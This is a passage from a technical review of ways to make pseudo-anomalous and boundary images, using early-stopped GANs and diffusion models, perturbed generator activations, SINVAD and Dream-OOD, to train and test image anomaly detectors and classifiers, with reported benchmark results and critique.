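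Without the third step, the detector did worse than with no second phase, although the averaged images are probably the more anomalous ones. For training this discriminator, it mattered more that the bad examples came from the network whose output it had to judge than how anomalous they were. The value of the early generator's unmodified copies is harder to assess. Dropping them lowered AUROC by 2.2 points, yet the training objective gives them a weight of only 0.001, against 0.999 for the pseudo-anomalies. Some of that drop may be chance, since the system's AUROC on MNIST had a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs.

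The system also did well on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 object categories. With one, three and five categories as the normal data, its AUROC was 98.2%, 97.7% and 98.1%. ALOCC, the detector whose design it builds on, scored 94.2%, 93.8% and 92.3%.

### How much the age of the old snapshot matters

Zaheer and colleagues chose the first epoch arbitrarily, reasoning that the generator had by then seen every training image once and still made visibly poor copies. They then tried each of the first ten epochs. On Ped2, every choice gave an AUROC that matched or came close to the best published results. A generator with the average weights of all earlier snapshots did about as well.

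This lets anyone building a detector pick almost any early epoch, but it is little help to an engineer who wants to control distance. The experiment measured the finished detector, not the images. The third step also sends every pseudo-anomaly through the same current generator, which may remove much of the difference between images from epoch 1 and epoch 10.

A longer version of the work replaces the fixed epoch with a rule. Zaheer, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilizing Adversarially Learned One-Class Novelty Detection Using Pseudo Anomalies*, keep two snapshots, a bad one and a good one, and compare them by reconstruction loss, the average error of their copies. After one epoch of ordinary training (three for one dataset), they check the generator at every training step. If it makes worse copies than the saved bad snapshot, it replaces that snapshot. Otherwise it can replace the good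 one. The first phase ends when

$$\frac{L_R(G_{\text{bad}})}{L_R(G_{\text{good}})} > 1.25,$$

that is, when the good snapshot's error is less than 80% of the bad one's. The rule selects by quality and ignores age. Because the loss goes up as well as down during this kind of training, the bad snapshot can even be the more recent one.

The ratio had a clearer effect than the starting epoch. On three datasets, the AUROC tended to rise with the ratio, and it jumped between 0.99 and 1.01, where the "bad" copies become worse than the good ones. Some generators never improve enough to reach ratios far above 1. Starting the search after up to five epochs made little difference, except for a slight drop on MNIST.

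Zaheer and colleagues also changed the way they combine two images. They averaged the images' codes inside the old autoencoder and decoded the result, rather than averaging the pixels before or after the old generator rebuilt them. On MNIST, this raised the mean AUROC over the training run from 96.2% to 97.7%, compared with 80.5% for the original detector. With this change and the new rule, the score on Ped2 was 98.3%. The method also worked on non-image data, raising the F1 score on records of computer network connections from 0.920 to 0.971. F1 combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

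### Snapshots chosen by how fast the loss falls

In *G2D* (2021), Pourreza, Mohammadi and colleagues use unfinished generators more directly. They train a generator on normal data to turn random numbers into images, and save it after every epoch. They then select several of these snapshots and draw the same number of images from each. Their detector consists only of a small classifier trained to separate these images from the normal ones.

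Pourreza and colleagues argue that an untrained generator almost always produces an anomaly, because normal images are a tiny fraction of all possible images. These anomalies are too far from the data to train a useful classifier. Close to the end of training, the generator produces images that resemble the normal ones in texture but differ in content, which they treat as lying on the boundary of the data. A fully trained generator produces normal images, which they suggest adding to the normal training set.

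To tell these stages apart without anomalies, they use a Wasserstein GAN. It replaces the discriminator with a critic, which gives each image an unrestricted score for realism. The gap between the average scores of real and generated images estimates how far apart the two distributions are. The loss therefore tends to fall as the images improve, which the loss of an ordinary GAN need not do. The rule compares the loss at epoch $i$ with the loss five epochs later:

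$$\Delta_i = L(i) - L(i+5)$$

A large drop in loss indicates a generator that still produces near-noise, a moderate drop indicates one near the boundary, and a drop close to zero indicates one that produces normal images. Someone still has to set the thresholds between these ranges. A more basic weakness is that the rule measures how fast the loss is falling, not how close the generator's images are to the data. A generator stuck far from the data also has a flat loss, so the rule would classify its images as normal.

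On Caltech-256, with the same numbers of normal categories as before, G2D had AUROCs of 95.7%, 95.1% and 93.9%. These were 1.3 to 1.6 points higher than ALOCC's but lower than those of *Old is Gold*. On Ped2, Pourreza and colleagues report an equal error rate (the error at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate) of 11% for G2D, 13% for ALOCC and 7% for *Old is Gold*.

They did not vary the choice of snapshots, so these figures cannot show whether the rule selects the best ones, or whether images from the boundary help more than images from elsewhere. The evidence that the images approach the data is a series of two-dimensional plots in which the generated points move closer to the real ones over the epochs. The plots were made with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together but distorts longer distances, so they show the direction of movement better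 than the amount.

### A diffusion model stopped at a chosen distance

Mirzae, Salehi and colleagues (2022), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, wanted a detector for near OOD images, such as a fox when the normal class is dogs. They train a diffusion model on the normal images and stop it early. They measure its progress with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute the FID, one passes real and generated images through a network trained for image recognition and compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the resulting features:

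$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{gen}} \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_{\text{real}} + \Sigma_{\text{gen}} - 2\,(\Sigma_{\text{real}}\Sigma_{\text{gen}})^{1/2}\Big)$$

A lower FID means the two sets of images are more alike. The stopping rule requires one complete training run to find the lowest FID the model can reach. Mirzae and colleagues then use the snapshot whose FID is about five times as high. For a single class of CIFAR-10, the lowest FID was about 8, so they stop at about 40. They describe the resulting images as varied, free of noise and different in content from the normal class, though the differences can be small.

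The detector starts from a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on a large collection of labelled photographs. Mirzae and colleagues fine-tune it to separate normal images from generated ones. They then score a new image by the squared distances between its features and those of the nearest normal training images.

They tested it with each CIFAR-10 class in turn as the normal one. The far anomalies were the other nine classes. The near anomalies were the CIFAR-100 class that the detector found hardest to tell from the normal class, for example wolves for dogs. The average AUROC depended strongly on when training stopped:

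| FID when training stopped | AUROC, other nine classes | AUROC, nearest CIFAR-100 class |
|---|---|---|
| No generated images used | 91.0% | 65.5% |
| Above 300 | 96.8% | 82.7% |
| 100 to 200 | 97.7% | 87.1% |
| 30 to 50 | 99.1% | 90.0% |
| Below 20 | 92.6% | 68.2% |

Mirzae and colleagues call the method robust, with at most 2% variation for "reasonable" FID scores, but their figures support this only over a narrow range. Stopping the generator's training too late lowered performance on near anomalies by nearly 22 points and removed almost all the benefit of the generated images. Stopping far too early lowered performance by 7 points.

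Images from very early in the generator's training are noisy, and the network can memorise the noise, as one of Hendrycks and colleagues' classifiers did. Images from very late in training look normal, so the network receives the same kind of image under both labels. Zheng and colleagues found this fault in GAN-made outliers. An engineer unsure where to stop should therefore stop sooner, at least when training a detector.

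The same FID can mean a different distance from the real images on different datasets. For larger images, Mirzae and colleagues stop training the generator at an FID of about 200, although on CIFAR-10 that level gave clearly worse results than 40. The FID also describes a whole set of images rather than any single image. A set in which every image is slightly odd can have the same FID as a set of mostly perfect images with a few very strange ones, and those two sets would make very different tests.

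On near anomalies, the next best detector, Transformaly, reached 82.3%, almost 8 points lower. Part of the lead over other detectors comes from the ViT. With an older network, ResNet-152, the generated images raised the AUROC on near anomalies from 58.5% to 74.7%. PANDA and MSAD, two detectors that use ResNet-152 in the paper's other comparisons, scored 76.8% and 79.5% without any generated anomalies. The snapshot images improved every network that Mirzae and colleagues tried, by 10 to 36 points.

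The method was much less competitive on MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of industrial products whose anomalies are manufacturing faults. It scored 86.4%, while PatchCore, which compares small patches of each image with stored normal ones, scored 99.6%. An unfinished generator tends to get the whole image somewhat wrong, so it may be bad at producing images that are perfect apart from one scratch.

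### Why a diffusion model should give smoother control

Mirzae and colleagues base their preference for diffusion models on the training loss. A diffusion model's loss is an upper limit on the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the real data, where $p$ is the density of the images it generates. If $q$ is the density of the data, that average splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[-\log p(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) + H(q)$$

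The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the data, so it stays constant during training. Lowering the average therefore lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$, which is zero when the model matches the data exactly. If the upper bound is close enough, a falling loss means that the generated distribution is approaching the real one, so stopping training slightly early should cause only a small error.

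A GAN's generator may get worse from one epoch to the next. Its loss measures a divergence between the generated and training distributions only when the discriminator is optimal for the current generator. In practice, training alternates between the two networks, and the discriminator lags or overshoots. Mirzae and colleagues point out that OpenGAN, a detector that also trains on GAN-made outliers, needs a validation set with real outliers to decide when to stop training.

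The argument about the loss is weaker than it looks, because this divergence barely depends on how far the anomalies are from the data. If a share $s$ of a model's images are anomalies and the rest follow the data perfectly, the divergence is $-\log(1-s)$. When half the images are anomalies, it is 0.69, whether they are foxes or static. A low loss therefore limits the share of anomalies but not their distance from the data. We can establish that the anomalies from a late diffusion snapshot tend to be near the data only by examining the images themselves.

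The diffusion model did better than the GANs on two measures that Mirzae and colleagues tracked during training. Its coverage and density rose steadily, while those of the GANs fluctuated or fell. Both measures use a neighbourhood around each real image in feature space, which extends to that image's $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood. Density is the average number of neighbourhoods that a generated image falls into, divided by $k$.

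They also trained the same detector on unfinished versions of several kinds of generator. For each dataset, the table gives the AUROC for the diffusion model and for the best of four GANs.

| Source of the generated images | CIFAR-10 | Weather photographs | White blood cells | MVTec-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 86.5% | 83.1% | 82.5% |
| Best GAN | 97.8% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |
| Diffusion model | 99.1% | 97.0% | 91.2% | 86.4% |

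On the weather and industrial images, the detector did worse with images from any of the GANs than with no generated images. Mirzae and colleagues suggest visible artefacts and lack of variety as the causes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness, though, because the images also differed in quality. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion images had higher density and coverage than those of any GAN, so the GAN snapshots may have been too far from the data. The weather images are better evidence that something besides distance matters, because StyleGAN-ADA's images had slightly higher density and slightly lower coverage than the diffusion model's, but the detector's AUROC was almost 15 points lower with them.

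### Anomalous input vectors and learned noise

A generator can also produce anomalies when its random inputs come from a different distribution than the one used in training. In *ALGAN*, Murase and Fukumizu (2022) train a GAN on input vectors of 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, then raise the standard deviation to 4 to generate pseudo-anomalies. The two kinds of vectors practically never overlap, because with 100 numbers in each, the ordinary ones have a length of about 10 and the pseudo-anomalous ones a length of about 40. The resulting images overlap far more, and Murase and Fukumizu describe the anomalous ones as only slightly degraded.

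They combine these images with stored images from earlier in training, and randomly replace half of the store with newer images as training goes on. The GAN's discriminator learns to separate all of them from real images and then acts as the detector. On MVTec-AD its average AUROC was 64.3% without either addition, 76.1% with the stored images, 77.9% with the anomalous vectors and 87.8% with both. On one product category, bottles, the AUROC was 85.9% with a standard deviation of 2, peaked at 94.8% with 4 and fell to 91.7% with 8. The standard deviation is easier for an engineer to control than a snapshot, because it needs only a finished generator and a single number. However, the results depend on real anomalies, because Murase and Fukumizu checked the detector every eight epochs on a validation set that contained defective products and kept the best version.

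The imperfection that Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Autoencoder's Weakness to Generate Pseudo Anomalies*, exploit is in the detector. An autoencoder $F$ that has trained on normal data often rebuilds anomalies well too, and so fails to flag them. A second network learns to find such failures. It receives a normal input $X$ and produces noise $\Delta X$, and the pseudo-anomaly is $X_P = X + \Delta X$. For inputs of $d$ numbers, this network minimises

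$$\frac{1}{d}\Big(\lVert F(X_P) - X_P \rVert^2 - \lambda \lVert \Delta X \rVert^2\Big).$$

The first term rewards inputs that the autoencoder copies accurately, and the second rewards strong noise. Together they favour the largest change that the autoencoder still reproduces. The autoencoder then trains to turn $X_P$ back into $X$, so it stops copying that kind of change, and the noise network has to find another.

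Compared with an autoencoder trained only on normal data, the AUROC rose from 92.5% to 94.6% on Ped2 and from 60.1% to 67.8% on CIFAR-10. With ordinary random noise, it reached at most 93.3% and 63.2%. Here $\lambda$ has the same role as the stopping point. High values made the detectors worse for Ped2 and network connections, but stronger noise worked better on CIFAR-10, where the anomalies are different kinds of object. The best distance for training outliers depends on where the real anomalies lie, which the engineer usually doesn't know.

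This method also needs the least change to be used for testing. If the autoencoder is the network under test, the engineer can freeze it and train only the noise network, which then produces altered inputs that the monitor accepts as normal. Astrid and colleagues did not use the method this way, and the engineer would have to check that the alterations are large enough that they should trigger an alarm.

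### Using snapshot images as test inputs

Mirzae and colleagues tested other detectors on their snapshot images. For each CIFAR-10 class, they mixed the real test images with an equal number of images from the early-stopped diffusion model. PANDA's AUROC fell to 57.7%, from 96.2% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 task. Transformaly scored 75.0%, and CSI, a detector trained without pretrained features, scored 87.4%. Their own detector scored 96.4%, but it had trained on images from the same source. In a fairer test, which used distorted images from StyleGAN-ADA, their detector scored 95.1% and the next best scored 83.1%.

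A low score like PANDA's could mean that the detector misses anomalies or that the images aren't anomalous. If a share $a$ of the supposed anomalies were indistinguishable from normal images, no detector could exceed an AUROC of $1 - a/2$ on average. PANDA's score by itself allows a share of up to 85%. CSI's higher score lowers that limit to about 25%, unless CSI was responding to traces left by the generator and not to what the images show. Mirzaei and colleagues say that the content of the images clearly differs from the normal class, and they print examples, but they don't report how many of the images differ.

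Having normal images among the outliers matters more in testing than in training. A detector can still learn from such a set, and even the snapshots with an FID below 20 gave slightly better results than using no generated images. In a test, a good network loses marks for correctly treating the normal images as normal, as in the datasets that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected.

A classifier with several classes also needs a different surrogate. The CIFAR-10 snapshots came from models trained on one class at a time. An unfinished picture of a dog that looks like a cat is an anomaly for a detector trained only on dogs, but a ten-class classifier should label it a cat. The engineer would have to train the surrogate on all ten classes, and the stopping rule may not work there. Mirzae and colleagues mention an FID of 2.2 for diffusion models trained on the whole of CIFAR-10. Five times that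 is 11, which is in the range where the single-class images had become too normal to be useful. FID also depends on the set of real images, so the single-class and ten-class values are not directly comparable, and the engineer would have to look at images from several snapshots before choosing one.

An engineer using the method from *Old is Gold* should use the averaged image $\bar{X}$ and skip the third assembly step, which prepares the image for one particular discriminator and may repair some of the faults that make it a useful test. The averaged image can still be ambiguous, because two overlapping digits can both remain readable, and a classifier that outputs either one isn't clearly wrong.

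An engineer testing a network also doesn't need to choose a single stopping point, because images at many distances from the data are more informative than images only at the distance that works best for training a detector. G2D already saves a generator for every epoch, so an engineer could give each one the same random numbers and record how the network's confidence changes as the image develops from noise into something normal. With a diffusion model, the engineer would also have to keep the random noise at each generation step the same across snapshots. Successive GAN snapshots can move away from the data as well as towards it, so the engineer would need to order the images by measured distance rather than by epoch.

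## Altering the internal activations of a trained generator

An engineer can also make a perturbed surrogate for the training data by altering a fully trained generator's internal activations while it generates an image, whereas the unfinished generators in the last section get their faults from training. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, built such a method to test trained classifiers and did not train any model on the resulting images.

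A test needs a correct answer to compare the network's output with, but a newly generated image has no label. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Most testers avoid it by changing a labelled image so little that the label must still hold, usually by limiting how much the pixel values can change. Such tests miss any fault that appears only when something visible changes, such as the sky behind a building.

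### How the method builds a test

The generator is BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet. It takes a class label as well as random numbers, and draws images of 512 by 512 pixels. A test takes four steps:

1. Generate an image of a chosen class, which serves as its label. Keep the image only if the classifier gets it right.
2. Choose a wrong class $t$ as the target.
3. Add a set of adjustable numbers $u_i$ to the output of layer $i$ of the generator, and let the remaining layers finish the image. All these numbers start at zero.
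4. Adjust them by gradient descent until the classifier assigns the altered image $x'$ to the target class by a margin $c$.

The last step minimises

$$L(u) = \max_{k\neq t} p_k(x') - p_t(x') + c,$$

where $p_k$ is the classifier's confidence in class $k$. The search succeeds when $L$ falls below zero. The gradient runs from the classifier's output back through the image and into the generator, and the weights of both networks stay fixed. One test takes 0.8 minutes on average.

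The change has to be small, or the image may stop showing its original class. Its magnitude is the Euclidean length of the vector of all the added numbers. In an earlier paper on the same method, *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) set an upper limit on this magnitude. The limit starts at 1 and grows by 3% plus 0.1 after each step, until the classifier errs. They also multiply each added number by the standard deviation of the activation it alters, so that a change of 1 means about the same for activations that vary a little as for those that vary a lot. The 2021 version sets no limit and relies on starting from zero and taking small steps to keep the change small.

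### Early layers and late layers

An image generator of this kind starts from a small grid of numbers and enlarges it layer by layer. In the Progressive GAN that Dunn and colleagues used for faces, the first grid is 4 by 4 and the last is 512 by 512. Each cell of the first grid corresponds to a block of 128 by 128 pixels, and every later layer builds on it. Changing one of these cells can therefore move an object or alter its shape, while changing a cell in the last grid affects only a few pixels and so alters edges and texture.

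The later layers also make the change fit the picture, because they turn altered activations into the kinds of image features they learned from the data. A change made directly to the pixels is made without regard to what the image shows. In one example, Dunn and colleagues altered all the layers until a classifier classified an image of a volcano as a goldfish. The sky darkened, lava erupted and a rocky outcrop appeared in the foreground, while the texture of the trees and clouds changed slightly.

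### Fault rates and the human judges

The 2020 experiments tested four ImageNet classifiers. Two had ordinary training, and the other two were ResNet50 networks made "pixel-robust" by adversarial training, which means training on images whose pixels an attacker has altered within a limit. The target class was random.

Five human judges checked the images. They first decided whether the unaltered image showed its intended class, and a majority could reject it. Those who had accepted it then judged whether the altered version showed the class, showed something else, had unclear content, or showed nothing meaningful.

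For all four classifiers, the search found a change that produced the target class for more than 80% of the starting images. The mean magnitude needed depended on which of BigGAN's 18 layers the search could alter:

| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet | All layers | First 6 | Middle 6 | Last 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 85.2% | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
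| Pixel-robust ResNet50, limit on total change | 57.9% | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| Pixel-robust ResNet50, limit on each pixel | 55.5% | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

A lower number means a less robust classifier, and only numbers in the same column are comparable. The table also shows that the search does not reliably find the smallest change. A search that can alter all layers can still choose a change confined to the middle six, so the figures for all layers should never be higher than those for the middle six. For three of the four classifiers, the figures for all layers are higher by more than half.

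The judges rejected about 28% of the starting images (53 of 192 in an average experiment), although the classifier had assigned each of them to the intended class. The 2021 paper did not use a new panel of judges and instead cites the earlier finding that about 80% of the altered images keep their class. If both rates hold for that paper, only about 58% of unchecked tests show the labelled class both before and after alteration. That is enough to find faults, but too low to treat the number of failures among unchecked tests as an error rate.

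### Faults planted on purpose

A wrong answer does not show what the classifier relied on, so Dunn and colleagues trained classifiers to have known faults. For one, they labelled several hundred pictures of palaces and castles by the sky alone, using "palace" if it was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy. They confirmed on held-out images that the classifier had learned this rule, then generated 100 tests in each direction, altering activations only in the generator's first six layers. They counted a test as revealing the fault if the sky had visibly changed to match the classifier's new label, for instance if clouds had appeared over a palace that the classifier now called a castle.

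| Planted rule | Tests revealing it, first class to second | Second class to first |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow, husky on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace under clear sky, castle under cloud | 67% | 73% |
| Screen switched on, monitor switched off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver sloping down, ballpoint pen sloping up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug with handle on the right, cup with handle on the left | 15% | 16% |
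| Alp in strong colours, volcano in weak colours | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd with tongue in, golden retriever with tongue out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange with leaves, lemon without | 69% | 11% |

The high figures are impressive because the search had no information about the planted rules. They would be more convincing if compared with the same count for a classifier without the fault, since turning an alp into a volcano might remove some colour anyway. Dunn and colleagues themselves judged the images, which they acknowledge is subjective.

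The low figures are partly due to the generator. It readily removed leaves from around oranges but seldom added them to lemons, probably because it rarely draws lemons with leaves. The method will miss any fault that depends on something the generator cannot draw. A different generator may help. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) reports that diffusion models produce up to 80% more valid, label-preserving inputs on complex datasets.

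The method produced at least 200 failing tests for each of the same pairs of classes on EfficientNet-B4 with no planted fault. These failures followed no rule as simple as "cloudy means castle", so an engineer would learn that the network confuses palaces with castles, but not necessarily what to fix.

### What pixel-level tests miss

Tests that alter the pixels of ImageNet images typically stay within a Euclidean distance of 3 from the original. Dunn and colleagues measured 1,000 of their own tests, and all were far beyond that limit. An image can change this much and keep its correct label, since even moving a dog across a lawn changes thousands of pixels.

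Different images could still expose the same fault. To check this, Dunn and colleagues gave the two pixel-robust networks tests that had fooled an ordinary classifier. If both kinds of test exposed the same faults, adversarial training should help equally with both.

| Tests made to fool | Accuracy of the pixel-robust networks on pixel-level tests | On activation tests |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 56% and 53% | 27% and 24% |
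| ResNet50 | 36% and 32% | 25% and 22% |

The robust networks were almost as accurate on the pixel-level tests for EfficientNet-B4 as on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but only about half as accurate on the activation tests. Some of that gap must come from images that no longer showed their intended class, but if a fifth of them had this problem, accuracy would fall only from 56% to about 45%. The gap is much narrower for tests made to fool ResNet50, so the evidence there is weaker.

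The 2020 magnitudes also show that adversarial training made ResNet50 14 to 19 times more robust to changes in the generator's last six layers but, less expectedly, cut its robustness to changes in the first six to about a third. Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary classifiers depend on texture, and that adversarial training pushes them towards coarse features, which can be just as unreliable. On MNIST, the same training neither helped nor harmed robustness to coarse changes. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) likewise found no positive association between robustness to pixel changes and robustness to changes in a generator's latent space, the space of its input codes.

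### When the right answer becomes abstention

In all these tests the network should still give the original class. For example, it should classify a palace under new clouds as a palace, however rare such pictures are in the training data. If an input belongs to no known class, the network should instead abstain, by reporting low confidence or triggering a detector. A tester who confuses these two cases will penalise the network for correct behaviour.

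Larger changes can turn one kind of test into the other. As the added numbers grow, the later layers receive activations unlike any in training, and eventually the generator produces an image that fits no class. The judges' four answers correspond to stages of this change. "Something else" may mean another of the 1,000 classes, which then becomes the right answer. If the image is unclear or meaningless, the right response is to abstain. Dunn and colleagues had no need to separate these cases and counted them all as a change of class.

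They found that a higher limit on magnitude lets through more images that have changed class, but no single magnitude marks the point where the class changes. One reason is that the effect of a given magnitude depends on the size of the layer. In the face generator, the first grid holds 8,192 numbers and the last about 8.4 million. Shifting every number by one standard deviation gives a magnitude of about 91 in the first grid and about 2,900 in the last. A magnitude of 91 spread evenly over the last grid would shift each number by only 0.03 standard deviations.

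The search changes activations in directions that fool the classifier and stops once the classifier errs, often while the class is still easy to recognise. To find where the class disappears, an engineer could instead change one layer's activations in random directions, generate images at increasing magnitudes and show them to judges. Images that most judges still recognise would test whether the classifier predicts the right class, and images that most call unclear or meaningless would test whether it abstains. When the judges disagree, neither response is clearly wrong, so it would be fairer to leave those images out of the score.

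BigGAN produces some candidates for abstention without any change to its activations. The judges did not recognise 28% of its starting images as the intended class, but the classifier did. Dunn and colleagues were right to discard these images for their purpose, but a tester interested in OOD inputs should keep them and check which ones show no known class.

The expected answer can also depend on which feature changes. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) alters single channels inside StyleGAN, a GAN whose channels often control one visible attribute each. If the task is to detect glasses, removing the glasses should change the classifier's answer, but altering the eyebrows should not. A vision-language model labels features as relevant or irrelevant to the task. If changing an irrelevant feature shifts the classifier's score by more than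 a threshold, the method reports a fault. The method assumes that every image has a correct class, so abstaining is never the expected answer.

### SINVAD and the search among realistic images

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, argue that a test is useful only if its input could plausibly occur. Their method, SINVAD, searches for unusual inputs to the generator without altering it. The surrogate for the training data is a variational autoencoder, and the images are again used only for testing.

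SINVAD encodes a real image $i_0$ and looks for a nearby code whose decoded image $i$ gets a different class from the classifier. It minimises

$$F(i) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if the predicted class is unchanged,} \\ |E(i) - E(i_0)| & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $E$ is the encoder. A genetic algorithm does the search. It starts from randomly shifted copies of the original code, keeps the ten best, combines pairs of them, adds small random changes and repeats. Unlike Dunn and colleagues' method, it needs only the classifier's outputs and no gradients.

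The generated images lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, as intended. On MNIST, the average gap between the two highest class probabilities was 0.06, compared with 0.996 for ordinary test images. On ImageNet-32, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the gap was 0.04, compared with 0.20.

The human study is more informative because it shows whether people find the same images ambiguous. Kang and colleagues started from 100 real digits and 100 real letters, and made a SINVAD image and two pixel-level adversarial images from each. About 300 people for each dataset rated how much an image resembled each of two classes, from 1 to 5. The confusion score is 5 minus the difference between the two ratings. SINVAD's version was the most confusing for 55% of the digits and 58% of the letters. Static would also score as confusing because it resembles neither class, but the sum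 of its two ratings would be very low. For SINVAD's digits the sum was 6.12, close to the 6.24 for real digits.

SINVAD tends to produce images such as a digit halfway between a 7 and a 9. Neither answer is clearly wrong, so the network should divide its confidence between the two. In other tests, one class remains right, or no class fits and the network should abstain. SINVAD's autoencoder does not label the images, so a person has to decide which case applies.

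The search can also reveal bad training data. Kang and colleagues swapped some labels between pairs of classes, then counted how often SINVAD could move an image from one class to the other. When up to 10% of MNIST labels were swapped, this success rate had a correlation of 0.88 with the share swapped, compared with 0.53 for test error. On ImageNet-32, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.45. When more than 20% of labels were swapped, test error correlated about as well as the success rate.

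The autoencoder's own errors can make the classifier fail, which limits what such tests can show. On ten ImageNet-32 classes, a classifier's accuracy fell from 67.4% to 59.5% when a very deep autoencoder encoded and decoded the test images, and to 32.6% with a simple one. An engineer should therefore run the classifier on the decoded original before attributing a failure to the search.

### Truncation as a control on realism

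StyleGAN offers a simpler control. It converts its random input into an intermediate code $w$, which an engineer can pull towards the average code $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

At $\psi = 1$ nothing changes, and lower values give more typical but less varied images. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) combined this truncation with a search that mixes in the code of a competing class until the classifier's prediction changes. People then checked 25 images for each setting. On MNIST they recognised 11 images without truncation and 20 at $\psi = 0.6$. On CIFAR-10 the count rose from 13 to 17, but with so few images that difference could easily be chance.

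One of their digits shows that whether a classifier passes can depend on which answer the test expects. At $\psi = 1$, people could not recognise the digit, but the classifier passed because it gave the intended class. It misclassified the digit at $\psi = 0.55$, where people could still recognise it. A test that expected the classifier to abstain on unrecognisable images would have failed it at $\psi = 1$ as well.

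Merabishvili and colleagues stopped at 0.5 because the images had already become much less varied and lower values would have reduced the variety further. They tried no values above 1, which would push the code away from the average, much as ALGAN's wider input vectors do, and should produce stranger images. The formula does not determine whether those images would fall outside the known classes or be odd members of them.

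## Image generators steered away from the known classes

Dunn and colleagues altered the numbers inside a generator. With a text-to-image diffusion model, an engineer can instead leave the network unchanged and alter the guidance it receives. The four methods in this section use Stable Diffusion, which was trained on about five billion captioned images and draws most common objects well. When its prompt names a known class, it is a surrogate for that class's training data. Disturbing the guidance makes it a perturbed surrogate, which tends to draw a competent picture of something slightly different. By contrast, a diffusion model stopped early in training makes mistakes because it has not yet been trained enough to draw well.

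All four research groups used the images to train OOD detectors. None used them to test a finished network.

Guidance acts at every denoising step. The model estimates the noise in the half-finished image $x_t$ twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, and takes the difference:

$$\psi(x_t,c) = \varepsilon(x_t,c) - \varepsilon(x_t)$$

The difference $\psi(x_t,c)$ is large where the prompt matters and small elsewhere. The model uses $\varepsilon(x_t) + s\,\psi(x_t,c)$ as its noise estimate, where a scale $s$ above 1 amplifies the prompt's influence. An engineer can change the prompt's vector, $\psi$, or the image between steps.

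In *Dream the Impossible*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested the simpler method of asking for unknown objects by name, using 900 ImageNet classes outside the 100 on which their classifier was trained. A detector trained on the resulting images had an average AUROC of 87.8%, below the 89.5% of an ordinary classifier trained without outliers. They argue that the most useful outliers lie at the edge of the known classes, and that such images are almost impossible to describe without knowing what they look like.

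### Dream-OOD and the sparse edge of a class

Their own method, Dream-OOD, perturbs the vector that stands for the class name in the prompt. To find out where the training images lie among such vectors, Du and colleagues train an image encoder. It turns each image into a vector $z$ of length 1, which should point in nearly the same direction as the text encoder's vector $T(y)$ for the image's class $y$. Training maximises

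$$\frac{e^{T(y)^\top z/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{T(y_j)^\top z/\tau}},$$

with $\tau = 0.1$, which gathers each class into a tight cluster. The method then makes an outlier in three steps:

1. Pick a training image at the sparse edge of the data, where the distance to the $k$-th nearest training vector is large.
2. Draw several new vectors around it from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and keep the one farthest from its own $k$-th nearest training vector.
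3. Rescale that vector to the length of the class name's vector, put it in the prompt in place of the name, and generate an image.

The variance controls how far the generated images are from the data. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.02 to 0.2 and preferred 0.03. As the variance grew, images that started from "jellyfish" and "ladybug" gradually stopped resembling those classes. At 0.2, the images were far out of distribution and did little to tighten the detector's boundary.

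If the variance is too small, the images still show the class. Du and colleagues used this in a companion experiment. They drew vectors around typical training images and added the resulting images to the classifier's training data under the original labels. Accuracy rose from 87.3% to 88.5% with a variance of 0.01, but did not rise with 0.03. The useful range for outliers therefore seems to begin not far above the range for ordinary images, although the two experiments are not quite parallel, since the outlier version starts from the edge of the data and keeps the farthest vector.

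Simpler ways of altering the class vector often missed this range. Random noise gave images that were either normal or far from the class, and noise trained to push them away took them much too far. The midpoint between two class vectors usually gave an ordinary image, not a mixture of the two classes. Du and colleagues trained a detector on each kind:

| How the outliers were made | AUROC, ImageNet-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
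|---|---|---|
| Names of other classes | 87.8% | 85.9% |
| Random noise on the class vector | 89.9% | 88.8% |
| Midpoint of two class vectors | 90.8% | 87.1% |
| Trained noise on the class vector | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| Dream-OOD | 92.0% | 90.2% |

ImageNet-100 consists of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Its OOD test sets were plants from iNaturalist, scenes from Places and SUN, and close-ups from Textures. Dream-OOD leads trained noise by only 0.6 points on ImageNet-100, perhaps because these test sets are too far from the known classes for outliers near those classes to help much.

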